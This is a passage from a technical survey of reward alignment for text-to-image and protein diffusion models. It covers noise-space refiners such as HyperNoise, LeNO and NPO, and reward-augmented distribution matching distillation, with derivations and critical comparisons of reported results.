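The PD-L1 results are too irregular to show a clear effect of the interval. The reward was 0.19 with an interval of 20 updates and 0.91 with an interval of 50, which suggests that runs vary a lot for other reasons. VIDD's main results for these three tasks also use the best interval for each, which probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. DAV refreshes the searcher after every update without the same problem, perhaps because its search does more work per update.

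Restarting each round from the base model's weights would not by itself prevent drift. If the training images still come from the previous round's student, a new student that fits them perfectly learns the same distribution whether it restarts or continues training. In practice, restarting could still help by discarding errors that build up over many updates, such as forgetting how to handle prompts outside the training set. VIDD and DAV both continue from the current weights.

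Tying training directly to the base model has a clearer effect, but it can reduce the reward gain. In DAV, the KL penalty raised ImageReward from 0.95 to 1.13 and diversity from 0.53 to 0.58, but it reduced the gain in aesthetic score by 40 percent. Su and colleagues found that starting some of VIDD's training trajectories from the base model increased diversity for PD-L1 binders and often improved overall performance. The best proportion of these trajectories varied by task, so developers would have to tune it for each new reward.

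## Experiments that train a network to choose the starting noise

A noise refiner limits drift by leaving the generator frozen and adjusting only the starting noise, so every image it produces is one that the original generator can make from some noise field. Loops that change the generator's weights need a penalty or a supply of reference data to keep the model from drifting.

### Why changing the noise can be enough

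Take a generator $g$ that turns a starting noise $z$ into an image $g(z)$ with no further randomness. One-step models work this way, and so do multi-step models with a deterministic sampler. The noise normally follows a Gaussian distribution $p_0$. Suppose it came instead from the tilted noise distribution

$$p_0^*(z) = \frac{1}{C}\;p_0(z)\,\exp\!\big(r(g(z))/\alpha\big)$$

In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) prove that if the noise distribution is tilted by the reward of the image each noise produces, the images follow the reward-tilted distribution exactly. Many noises may produce the same image $x$, but they all have the same reward, so tilting multiplies each of their probabilities by the same factor. The probability of $x$ is therefore multiplied by that factor too.

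In the earlier example with three types of image, tilting the noise at $\alpha = 1$ gives the same shares as one round of exponential weighting (40, 39 and 21 percent) without changing the generator.

The tilted noise distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the Gaussian of any noise distribution that produces the target images. This divergence equals the KL divergence between the tilted images and the base model's images, so in principle changing only the starting noise loses nothing. The result does not hold for a stochastic sampler, where reaching the tilted distribution would also require changing the later steps.

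The theorem shows that a suitable noise distribution exists, but sampling from it is hard. The starting noise for a 512-pixel Stable Diffusion image has 16,384 numbers (four channels on a 64-by-64 grid), and most random draws produce images with ordinary rewards. A refiner has to learn to map ordinary noise to better noise.

### Refiners that learn from examples

The most direct approach is to collect pairs of ordinary and improved noises and train a network to predict one from the other. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Golden Noise for Diffusion Models*, made 100,000 such pairs, each with its own prompt:

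1. Draw a random noise $x_T$ and take one denoising step with strong guidance.
2. Run the deterministic DDIM sampler backwards for one step with weaker guidance, which gives a new noise $x_T'$.
3. Generate an image from each noise and score both with a human-preference model such as HPSv2.
4. Keep the pair only if the new image scores higher by more than a set margin.

With equal guidance scales, the forward and backward steps would nearly cancel. With unequal scales, the DDIM formulas leave a remainder. If the network's predictions barely change over one step, it works out as

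$$x_T' \approx x_T - \kappa\,(w_{\text{strong}} - w_{\text{weak}})\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_T, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\big]$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive number set by the noise schedule. The new noise has moved slightly in the direction in which guidance would push the image. Golden Noise is therefore partly a form of guidance distillation, with the preference model discarding the cases where the push did harm.

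The refiner is small. One branch treats the noise as a matrix and predicts new singular values for it, because the two noises in a pair have very similar singular vectors. The other branch predicts the remaining difference using the prompt. The refiner adds about 3 percent to the time per image.

Zhou and colleagues report better scores on six preference metrics for SDXL and two other models. One of the six, HPSv2, isn't a held-out metric when it is also used to filter the pairs. The refiner may not transfer to every related generator. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) applied the SDXL version to SDXL-Turbo without retraining, and ImageReward barely changed (0.762 against 0.761).

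In *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance*, Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2024) designed NoiseRefine to replace guidance entirely. They first generated images with guidance, then ran the sampler backwards without it to find noises from which the unguided model could reproduce those images. Across 10,000 pairs of original and recovered noise, the two differed only slightly, mostly in the low frequencies, which are broad patches rather than fine grain and act as a rough layout for the picture.

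The refiner is a copy of the diffusion model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The refiner changes the starting noise, and the frozen model then denoises it without guidance. The loss is the squared distance between the resulting image and the guided image generated from the original noise. The recovered noises were not used as training targets because running a sampler backwards introduces errors.

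Sending gradients back through every denoising step would take too much memory, so Ahn and colleagues treat the network's prediction at each step as a constant. Only the sampler's fixed multipliers remain, and their product is a single positive number. The gradient for the noise is then proportional to the difference between the two images. If the guided image is darker in the upper left, training makes the noise darker there. In their test, this shortcut converged faster than the full gradient.

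Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the training images, using classifier-free guidance and a second guidance method that improves structure. In the test of an aesthetic filter's effect, the filter removed about three quarters of the images. About 50,000 pairs of text and generated images were enough for training. The table shows FID and Inception Score for MS-COCO captions, and ImageReward for DrawBench, whose prompts were not used in training.

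| Starting noise | Guidance | FID | Inception Score | ImageReward | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 42.71 | 20.86 | −1.40 | 1.36 |
| Refined | No | 11.39 | 35.73 | −0.29 | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 13.38 | 37.64 | −0.02 | 2.59 |

The refined noise retains 80 percent of guidance's gain in ImageReward and 89 percent of its gain in Inception Score. Its FID is lower than guidance's, but as with other students of guidance, that doesn't mean it is better than guidance. In a study with 45 participants, refined noise got 54 percent of the votes for image quality and 52 percent for following the prompt, which is close to a tie. Ahn and colleagues cite the Inception Score as evidence that refined noise gives more diverse images than guidance, but their table shows a lower score for refined noise.

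They compared this with fine-tuning the denoiser and found that the refiner converged faster, while the denoiser's loss often exploded. The published evidence consists of sample images after equal numbers of updates. The explosions may mean that the denoiser needed gentler training settings. Fine-tuning can also be fast, as when Meng and colleagues distilled guidance into Stable Diffusion's weights in 3,000 updates, using an exact target at each step.

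### Deriving a loss from the reward

HyperNoise, the method in *Noise Hypernetworks*, needs no example pairs and learns from the reward itself. Its refiner $f$ outputs a correction, so the generator receives $\hat z = z + f(z)$. Write $p_f$ for the distribution of $\hat z$. The goal is to bring $p_f$ close to the tilted noise distribution, and with $\alpha = 1$ the KL between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, p_0^*) = \mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, p_0) - \mathbb{E}\big[r(g(\hat z))\big] + \log C$$

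The constant $\log C$ doesn't affect training, and the average reward is easy to estimate from samples. The difficult term is the KL from the Gaussian, which Eyring and colleagues work out in three steps:

1. If the map from $z$ to $\hat z$ is invertible, the density of the refined noise at $\hat z$ is $p_0(z)/|\det(I + J)|$. Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $z$, and the determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes the space around $z$.
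2. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is $-\lVert z\rVert^2/2$ plus a constant. Therefore $\log p_0(z) - \log p_0(\hat z) = z \cdot f(z) + \tfrac12\lVert f(z)\rVert^2$.
3. Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts for Gaussian variables, gives $\mathbb{E}[z \cdot f(z)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tr}\,J]$.

Putting these together,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\lVert f(z)\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,J - \log|\det(I+J)|\Big]$$

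The determinant is far too expensive to compute for a large network. When $J$ is small, however, the last two terms nearly cancel, and dropping them leaves the loss that HyperNoise uses:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\tfrac12\lVert f(z)\rVert^2 - r\big(g(z + f(z))\big)\Big]$$

Because the penalty applies to the noise, training does not require computing the probability of a finished image, which is intractable for a one-step generator. It requires only random noises, prompts, the frozen generator and a differentiable reward.

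### How good the approximation is

The derivation relies on a Lipschitz condition. There must be a number $L < 1$ such that moving the input by any distance changes the correction by at most $L$ times that distance. The map is then invertible, and the size of the dropped terms is at most

$$d\,\big(-\log(1-L) - L\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the noise. For $d = 16{,}384$, the bound is 0.8 nats at $L = 0.01$, 88 nats at $L = 0.1$ and more than 3,000 nats at $L = 0.5$. For comparison, best-of-64 moves a model only 3.17 nats from its base. The bound is therefore informative only when the correction hardly varies from one noise to another.

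The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, or about as large. Two refiners with $L = 0.1$ illustrate this. One groups the noise values into pairs and rotates each pair by 0.1 radians, and the other shrinks every value by 10 percent. The penalty $\tfrac12\lVert f\rVert^2$ averages 82 nats for both, so it cannot distinguish them. But rotation leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged, so its true KL is zero, while the true KL for shrinking is 170 nats.

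Eyring and colleagues don't enforce $L < 1$ during training. They start with $f = 0$, where the error is zero, and expect the penalty to keep the derivatives small. This is plausible for smooth corrections, but a small correction can still change steeply from one noise to the next. The theory is a good reason to try the loss, but evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

### The redness test and direct tuning

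The reward in the first experiment is easy to hack. It measures how much stronger an image's red channel is than the average of its green and blue channels. Eyring and colleagues trained on 30 prompts with SANA-Sprint, a fast text-to-image model with 0.6 billion parameters, and tested on four other prompts, for a parrot, a dolphin, a train and a car. They used ImageReward as a held-out metric of whether the images still matched their prompts.

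One experiment compared HyperNoise with LoRA tuning of the generator itself, using the same number of trainable parameters. Direct tuning made the images redder but less recognizable, and ImageReward fell. HyperNoise increased redness with little loss in ImageReward. Direct tuning used a learning rate ten times lower, because at the higher rate the generator collapsed to pure red images within a few updates.

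The test shows that the frozen generator and the penalty together prevent an obvious kind of reward hacking. It doesn't separate their effects, since the direct run apparently had no penalty for moving away from the base model. A generator tuned with such a penalty might also have kept the parrots in its images.

For the main experiments, the reward was ReNO's weighted mixture of four reward models. Training used about 70,000 prompts and six H100 GPUs. The refiner was the generator with LoRA added and its last layer changed to output only the correction. Earlier versions that didn't reuse the generator's weights had trouble learning from the prompts. The results for SANA-Sprint on GenEval, whose prompts and checker were not part of training, were:

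| Generator steps | Base model | Direct LoRA tuning | HyperNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Eyring and colleagues trained with only one generator step, yet the refiner also helped with two and four steps. Direct tuning hurt more as the number of steps rose, presumably because its changes to the weights affected every step. The refiner acts only once, before sampling starts.

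HyperNoise takes one extra network evaluation, so its one-step version uses about as much compute as the base model with two steps. At equal compute, its lead is 0.03 (0.75 against 0.72) instead of 0.05. It still beats the four-step base model. The scores that improved most were for placing objects correctly, from 0.41 to 0.51, and for showing two objects, from 0.80 to 0.88. Colour accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.85.

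The comparison with direct tuning is less conclusive than the gain over the base model. A tuned generator that scores below its starting point has probably trained too long or too hard on the reward, and an earlier checkpoint or a penalty could have narrowed the gap. Reward hacking is common enough under direct tuning to make the result believable, but one baseline isn't enough to determine how much of HyperNoise's advantage comes from working in noise space.

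HyperNoise also raised the GenEval scores of two other generators, SD-Turbo (from 0.49 to 0.57) and the 12-billion-parameter FLUX-schnell (from 0.68 to 0.72). On all three generators, its scores were still lower than those of ReNO, which optimizes the noise during inference.

### Nearby noises and nearby distributions

Eyring and colleagues argue that controlling the noise also controls the images. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL between them. Applied to a frozen generator, it gives

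$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{refined images} \,\|\, \text{base images}) \le \mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, p_0)$$

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) seem to claim the opposite. Their first proposition is that closeness in noise space does not imply closeness in the distribution of images. They studied live search, which optimizes the noise for one image at a time, and showed that tiny changes to the noise can produce markedly different images for the same prompt.

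The two claims are compatible because the data-processing inequality compares whole distributions of noise, while MIRA's proposition compares two individual noise vectors. In the rotation example, rotating each noise vector may change every picture, but the rotated vectors still have the same Gaussian distribution, so the distribution of pictures stays the same.

However, MIRA's warning applies to the loss that HyperNoise minimizes, because that loss penalizes the distance between individual noises as a substitute for the KL. Suppose 1 percent of noises lead to high-reward images and lie in thin layers spread evenly among the others. A refiner could move all the other noises a tiny distance into the nearest layer. The penalty $\tfrac12\lVert f\rVert^2$ would be close to zero, even though all the images would now come from 1 percent of the original distribution and the KL would be about $\log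 100 = 4.6$ nats. The inequality still holds, but the approximation fails because such a refiner would need corrections that change steeply between neighbouring noises, which violates the Lipschitz condition.

A small KL divergence doesn't rule out reward hacking either. If one in 100 base images exploits a flaw in the reward model, a refiner that produces only those images, in their original proportions, is 4.6 nats from the base model. Zhai and colleagues observed hacking with a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5 when they used DNO, which optimizes the noise at inference time and penalizes improbable noise vectors. When they optimized the aesthetic score for a prompt asking for a fly, they got a high-scoring image without a fly. When they rewarded darkness, the images became almost black and lost the white cat in the prompt.

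To reduce reward hacking, MIRA penalizes how far the images themselves move from those that the unoptimized noise would give. It approximates that distance by comparing the size of the model's scores along the two sampling paths. In a human study, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80 percent of the time. DNO optimizes all the noises injected during sampling, separately for each image, so it has more freedom to exploit a reward than a refiner that applies one learned rule to every prompt. But DNO's reward hacking occurred with the generator's weights frozen, so freezing them is not enough to prevent it.

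### Rewards without gradients

Like ReNO, HyperNoise needs a differentiable reward, but two methods from 2026 need only a number. Kim and colleagues train LeNO (learning noise optimization) by trying several corrections to the same noise and comparing the results. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and a starting noise $z$.
2. Predict an average correction $\mu(z, c)$ and draw $K$ variations of it, $a_i = \eta\,\mu(z,c) + \sigma\epsilon_i$.
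3. Add each correction to $z$ and rescale the result to the original length of $z$.
4. Generate an image from each of the $K$ noises and score it.
5. Make corrections with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

The sizes $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are fixed, and each $\epsilon_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise. After training, the refiner draws one correction per image and doesn't call the reward.

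The added randomness also gives a cleaner guarantee than the one for HyperNoise. If $\mu$ is zero, adding Gaussian noise and restoring the length only changes the direction of $z$ at random, which leaves its distribution Gaussian. Any departure must therefore come from $\mu$, and Kim and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) \le \frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \mu(z,c)\rVert^2$$

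where $q$ is the distribution of the corrected noise. This is a true upper bound and needs no Lipschitz condition. The price is a stricter penalty. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the value that worked best in their tests with PickScore, it is 25 times as large as HyperNoise's penalty for a correction of the same size. In training, they normalize the rewards and tune the strength of the penalty separately, so the loss doesn't target one fixed tilted distribution.

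They also tested whether the refiner needs the starting noise as input. When they gave it only the prompt, the reward rose a little and then stalled, whereas with the full version it kept rising. A useful correction evidently depends on the particular noise as well as the prompt.

For images, they trained a separate refiner for each of three rewards on SDXL-Turbo and ran HyperNoise as a baseline:

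| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.339 | 21.932 | 0.761 |
| HyperNoise | 5.382 | 21.951 | 0.939 |
| LeNO | 5.460 | 22.715 | 1.019 |

LeNO is ahead on all three rewards, but HyperNoise's results are suspiciously weak. HyperNoise has access to exact gradients, yet it raised PickScore by only 0.02, compared with 0.78 for LeNO. Its loss balances the reward against a fixed penalty, so a reward that varies over a narrow range has little influence unless the developer rescales it. Poor scaling could explain the small gain. LeNO avoids this problem by normalizing rewards within each group of candidates.

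With the mixed reward on SANA-Sprint, LeNO and HyperNoise have almost the same GenEval scores, 0.70 and 0.71. However, Kim and colleagues list the base model at 0.67, while Eyring and colleagues measured 0.70 for the base and 0.75 for HyperNoise. The improvements over the base model, 0.03 to 0.05, are therefore safer to compare than the scores.

LeNO's greater advantage is in protein design, where HyperNoise can't be used. To compute the reward, one program designs amino-acid sequences for a generated backbone and another predicts how they fold. The share of backbones that passed this test rose from 15 to 31 percent for one generator and from 29 to 42 percent for a larger one, but the structures became slightly more alike. Training took about 36,000 reward queries. ZeNO, a live method that also works without gradients, used 480 queries per backbone, so LeNO uses fewer queries in total after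 about 75 backbones.

Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, replace the single correction with a whole flow model over noises. Their method, Noise Policy Optimization (NPO), learns a velocity field $v$ that carries Gaussian noise to better noise in several small steps. This allows more complicated changes than one correction does. In each round, NPO draws noises from the current flow, scores the resulting images, and computes the advantage $A$ of each noise, which is its reward minus the average. It then mixes each noise with fresh Gaussian noise and trains on

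$$\mathbb{E}\Big[A\hat\rho\; w(t)\,\lVert v(z_t,t) - u_t\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert v(z_t,t) - v_{\text{ref}}(z_t,t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first part is ordinary flow-matching training on the noises, weighted by advantage, so the flow becomes more likely to produce good noises and less likely to produce bad ones. The factor $\hat\rho$ corrects for the age of the samples, and training treats $A\hat\rho$ as a constant. The second part keeps the flow near a reference $v_{\text{ref}}$ that maps Gaussian noise to Gaussian noise. Training uses only the noises the flow finally produces, so it doesn't have to compute probabilities along each path. NPO reached the same rewards with fewer reward evaluations than a version that computes those probabilities.

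Shin and colleagues tested NPO on images, text and proteins:

| Task | Base model | NPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo, aesthetic score | 6.09 | 6.46 | 6.57 ($n=32$) |
| Four-step language model, topic score | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.96 ($n=64$) |
| Protein backbones, structure score | −0.85 | 0.81 | −0.29 ($n=256$) |

NPO retained 77 percent of the gain from best-of-32 on images and nearly all of the gain from best-of-64 on text. On proteins it did much better than best-of-256, though the result varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A trained flow can outperform best-of-n because it isn't subject to the $n$-fold limit on best-of-n.

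The experiments also compared NPO with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that tunes the model directly. With four-step SANA-Sprint, Flow-GRPO raised the target rewards but substantially lowered ImageReward and diversity, both of which NPO preserved better. On proteins, none of the backbones from the Flow-GRPO model passed the design test. The main experiments don't include HyperNoise, and the aesthetic scores for NPO and LeNO come from different generators, so NPO can't be reliably ranked against either method.

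| Method | Training signal | What the reward must supply | Added cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Noise | Filtered pairs of noises | A score, for filtering | About 3 percent more time |
| NoiseRefine | Guided images | Nothing, or a score for filtering | 11 percent more time than unguided sampling |
| HyperNoise | The reward's gradient | A gradient | One pass of a network the size of the generator |
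| LeNO | Comparisons among nearby noises | A score | One pass of a network the size of the generator |
| NPO | Scores of noises from the current flow | A score | 2.2 to 2.6 times the generator's time in total |

For a one-step generator, a refiner of equal size roughly doubles the number of network evaluations. The same refiner would add little computation to a 30-step model, but training HyperNoise on such a model would require backpropagating the reward's gradient through all 30 steps. LeNO and NPO avoid this backpropagation, though they still generate many complete images during training.

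### What the frozen generator cannot make

No refiner can produce an image that the frozen generator never outputs. The tilted distribution multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an image with zero probability still has zero probability after tilting. If no starting noise gives a clock showing twenty past four, choosing the noise better won't help. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that it applies to every method that aims at the tilted distribution, including those that change the weights. In practice, a directly tuned generator can still produce images that the base model never would, whether or not they are improvements.

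Images that the model can produce, but only very rarely, are also hard to reach. If one noise in a million gives the right picture, a refiner that always finds such noises must have an output distribution at least 13.8 nats from the Gaussian in KL divergence, and its penalty discourages moving that far. LeNO and NPO would also need to encounter some of those noises, or at least some that partly succeed, before they could learn from them.

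On GenEval, SD-Turbo placed objects correctly for only 7 percent of prompts that specified their positions. HyperNoise doubled that to 14 percent, and live optimization with ReNO reached 11 percent. On counting, SD-Turbo succeeded 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for HyperNoise and 60 percent for ReNO.

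## Experiments that add a reward to few-step distillation

A noise refiner is limited to images that its frozen generator can already make. Step distillation trains a new generator anyway, so developers can add a reward to that training to aim for a student that is both faster and better than its teacher. Most such methods from 2026 build on distribution matching distillation (DMD) and differ in how they use the reward to train the student.

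### Distribution matching distillation

In progressive distillation, the student learns to produce the same output as the teacher from the same noise. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) relaxed this requirement by training the student to match the teacher's distribution of images, so the two models may produce different images from the same noise.

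Training involves a one-step generator $G$, a frozen teacher, and a fake-score network, which is a diffusion model that trains on the generator's own images. All three start as copies of the same model. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a noise $z$ and generate an image $x = G(z)$.
2. Add noise to the image to get $x_t$ at a random time $t$.
3. Run the teacher and the fake-score network on $x_t$. Each predicts a clean image, $\hat x_{\text{real}}$ and $\hat x_{\text{fake}}$.
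4. Adjust the generator so that $x$ moves in the direction $\hat x_{\text{real}} - \hat x_{\text{fake}}$.
5. Train the fake-score network to recover $x$ from $x_t$, so that it keeps up with the changing generator.

Step 4 follows the gradient of the reverse KL between the noisy versions of the two distributions:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda_t\,\big(s_{\text{fake}}(x_t) - s_{\text{real}}(x_t)\big)\,\frac{dG}{d\theta}\Big], \qquad s(x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t\hat x - x_t}{\sigma_t^2}$$

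Here $\lambda_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. If the student generates too many dogs facing the camera, the fake-score network's predictions lean towards such dogs more than the teacher's do, and the difference moves the student's images towards other poses. When the student's distribution matches the teacher's, the predictions agree and the updates stop. With the teacher's score alone, every image would drift to the nearest cluster of likely images.

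Adding noise makes the student's and teacher's distributions overlap, which matters because the student's clean images may lie where the teacher assigns almost no probability and its score is unreliable. A student trained with reverse KL can still fail to produce some kinds of images that the teacher does, so Yin and colleagues added a second loss that compares the student's and teacher's images for a small, precomputed set of noise inputs.

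The one-step student of Stable Diffusion trained with distribution matching distillation (DMD) reached an FID of 11.49 on MS-COCO captions, comparable to the original model, and took 90 milliseconds per image instead of 2,590. Later versions usually take four steps. DMD2 adds fresh noise to each prediction before the next step, while trajectory distribution matching (TDM) uses a deterministic sampler and matches the teacher's distribution at every step.

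### Guidance as an implicit reward

A distribution-matching student usually learns from a guided teacher. In that case it is already maximizing a reward, even if the developer never chose one. The link comes from Diff-Instruct++, a 2024 method for one-step generators that adds an explicit reward $R$ to distribution matching. Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, write the direction of its update as

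$$s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{teacher}} - \lambda\,\nabla R$$

Now leave out $R$ and replace the teacher's score with the guided one. Classifier-free guidance at scale $w$ adds $w$ times the difference between the prompted and unprompted scores, and a difference of scores is the gradient of a log-ratio. The direction becomes

$$s_{\text{student}}(x_t) - s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid c) - w\,\nabla\log\frac{p_t(x_t \mid c)}{p_t(x_t)}$$

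This expression has the same form, with $w$ in place of $\lambda$. The implicit reward is the logarithm of how much more likely the noisy image is with the prompt than without it, and the rest is a KL penalty that keeps the student close to the unguided teacher.

However, the reward applies to noisy images, and each noise level has a different target, so the trained student is a compromise between them. In the earlier bell-curve example, with variance 1 for the prompted data and 2 for the unprompted data, the clean target at $w = 2$ has variance 0.5. With added noise of variance 1, the target corresponds to a student with variance 0.2. With noise of variance 4, the target is narrower than the noise itself, so the term for that noise level pushes the student towards a single point. The student's final variance lies between 0 and 0.5, depending on how training weights the noise levels.

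Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, summarize another method, Decoupled DMD, which treats guidance as the driver of a few-step student's generation and distribution matching as a regularizer.

In *GDMD*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured scores for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M) that fit this description. The teacher's ImageReward was −0.38 without guidance and 1.08 with it. A four-step DMD student, which runs without guidance, scored 0.97, closing 93 percent of that gap. On GenEval, the unguided teacher scored 0.22, the guided teacher 0.62 and the student 0.63. Nearly all of the student's lead over the unguided teacher could therefore come from the implicit reward. A conclusive test would also distill a student from the unguided teacher.

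### Adding the reward's gradient

The simplest way to include an explicit reward is to add its gradient to the distillation loss. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) does this with a consistency model, a student that learns to map any point on the teacher's deterministic path directly to the path's endpoint. Neighbouring points on a path share an endpoint, so training penalizes the student for predicting different endpoints for them.

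Each distillation update already produces a one-step prediction of a clean image. Li and colleagues gave this image to a reward model and subtracted a multiple of its score from the loss. The gradient passes through only one network evaluation, which takes less memory than backpropagating through a whole sampler.

In a human evaluation by Li and colleagues, people preferred the student's two-step images to 50-step images from its teacher, Stable Diffusion 2.1. But training the student directly on ImageReward filled its images with fine-grained noise. Li and colleagues removed the noise by training a small proxy on compressed images to match the reward model's preferences, then optimizing the student against the proxy instead. The resulting student also had a better FID and a better score from a human-preference model than a student trained without any reward. Because the proxy learns only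 from comparisons, the original reward no longer has to be differentiable.

DMDR (2025) combined a reward with DMD. According to Dong and colleagues, DMDR needs an initial phase of pure distillation because a new few-step student produces images too poor to score reliably. They also argue that the reward and the distillation loss can push the student in different directions.

Their method, GDMD, scores the distillation update instead of the current image. DMD tries to move an image $x$ to a target, which is $x$ plus the difference between the two scores. GDMD decodes this target into a picture and gives it to the reward model. It then converts the improvement over $x$ into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no improvement. The reward part of the loss is smallest when the student's prediction is

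$$v = v_{\text{old}} + (2r - 1)\,(v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

At $r = 1$ the student moves all the way to the target, at $r = 0.75$ it moves halfway, and at $r = 0$ it moves the full distance in the opposite direction. Ordinary DMD training continues alongside these updates, with ten times their weight. The method needs only the reward's value.

Dong and colleagues compared GDMD with other ways of adding a reward to DMD on SD3-M. All the students trained with a reward used CLIPScore and HPSv2.

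| Training | CLIPScore (trained) | HPSv2 (trained) | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided teacher, 100 evaluations | 0.294 | 0.281 | 22.32 | 1.08 |
| DMD only | 0.286 | 0.289 | 21.62 | 0.97 |
| DMD + reward gradient | 0.290 | 0.293 | 21.65 | 1.01 |
| DMD + GRPO | 0.293 | 0.296 | 22.36 | 1.13 |
| DMD + DiffusionNFT | 0.293 | 0.289 | 22.38 | 1.16 |
| GDMD | 0.293 | 0.308 | 22.46 | 1.27 |

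GRPO and DiffusionNFT are reinforcement-learning methods that compare several images for the same prompt. The reward gradient improved the held-out scores least, although CLIPScore and HPSv2 both have exact gradients. The last three rows have almost the same CLIPScore but differ clearly in ImageReward, so CLIPScore alone is not enough to identify the best student. GDMD has the best HPSv2 score, but GRPO scores higher than DiffusionNFT on HPSv2 and slightly lower on both held-out metrics.

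### Learning a substitute for the reward

Many useful rewards have no gradient. Examples are the GenEval checker, which counts objects, and text-recognition programs, which check whether the requested words are legible. Reinforcement learning for ordinary diffusion models handles such rewards by weighting the denoising loss, but this works poorly for few-step students. The denoising loss is a squared error, so the best prediction under it is an average of many possible images. A 40-step sampler can sharpen that average in later steps, but a four-step student has few or no steps left to do so. In *TDM-R1*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) added such a loss directly to TDM and got blurry images whose scores fell again later in training.

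They instead trained a second diffusion model as a differentiable substitute for the reward. It scores an image by how much more likely the image is under this model than under a slowly updated copy of it:

$$\tilde r(x, c) \approx \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\phi(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}\right] + \text{constant}$$

Each round of training has four parts:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt with the four-step student, and score them with the real reward.
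2. Split the group into images above and below its average. Train the substitute to rate the better group higher, giving more weight to images far from the average.
3. Update the fake-score network on the student's images.
4. Update the student to raise the substitute's score while the TDM loss keeps it close to the teacher.

Suppose two of eight images show the requested three clocks, and each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure 0. A success then lies 1.73 standard deviations above the average reward, and a failure lies 0.58 below it. Each success therefore has three times the weight of a failure, so the two successes together have the same weight as the six failures.

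The substitute also learns to score the noisy images between steps. TDM's deterministic sampler helps because each noisy image leads to exactly one final image and can be assigned that image's reward. With a stochastic sampler, the final reward would be only one random outcome for that noisy image. Luo and colleagues found that the stochastic version learned more slowly and ended with a lower score.

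The substitute is an image generator that scored 0.89 on GenEval with 80 evaluations, while the four-step student that learned from it scored 0.92. Luo and colleagues explain that a model can be a good reward without being a good sampler. But the student follows the gradient of a learned approximation, and Xiu and Li (2026) point out in *Reinforcing Few-Step Diffusion Models via Shadow Posterior Matching* that the student can exploit the approximation's errors.

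### Matching a reward-tilted target

Huang and colleagues derive their loss from a target distribution, the teacher's distribution tilted by $\exp(\beta r)$. They minimize the reverse KL from the student to this target. As in HyperNoise's derivation, this splits into a KL from the student to the untilted distribution, here the teacher's, and a reward term, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r]$. DMD minimizes the KL term, so adding a reward to DMD already trains the student toward the reward-tilted distribution. If the teacher is guided, the objective contains two rewards, the implicit one from guidance and the explicit one, $r$.

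Their method, RTDMD, uses a four-step sampler that adds random noise after each of the first three steps, so GRPO can make the noises that led to higher-reward images more likely. The last step adds no noise, and RTDMD backpropagates the reward's gradient through it. To find out which steps caused a difference in reward, RTDMD varies the noise at only two of the three random steps and shares the remaining noise across the group. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), sharing noise this way raised PickScore from 23.31 to 23.45, and adding the gradient through the last step raised it to 23.57. Huang and colleagues say the gradient consistently improved performance, but HPSv2 fell slightly in both of their comparisons.

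In practice, the target tilt changes during training because GRPO divides reward differences by their standard deviation within each group. As the images become more alike, the standard deviation falls and the reward term grows stronger relative to the KL term. If the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, for example, the same difference in reward has ten times the effect.

Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues (2026), in *DualHeads*, aim at a similar target without the teacher's score or a fake-score network. They attach two small classifiers to a frozen diffusion model:

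- The reference head $D$ learns to tell reference images from the student's images. A perfect classifier of this kind outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities, and the average of this output over the student's images is minus the KL divergence.
- The reward head $R$ learns which of several images for a prompt scored higher.

The student maximizes $\lambda_D D + \lambda_R R$. If both heads are perfect, this is the same as maximizing the reward with a KL penalty, and the ratio $\lambda_D/\lambda_R$ sets the penalty's strength. The student stays close to the reference images the developer supplies, so their quality and variety matter. Zhu and colleagues discard both heads after training, so they add no compute at sampling time.

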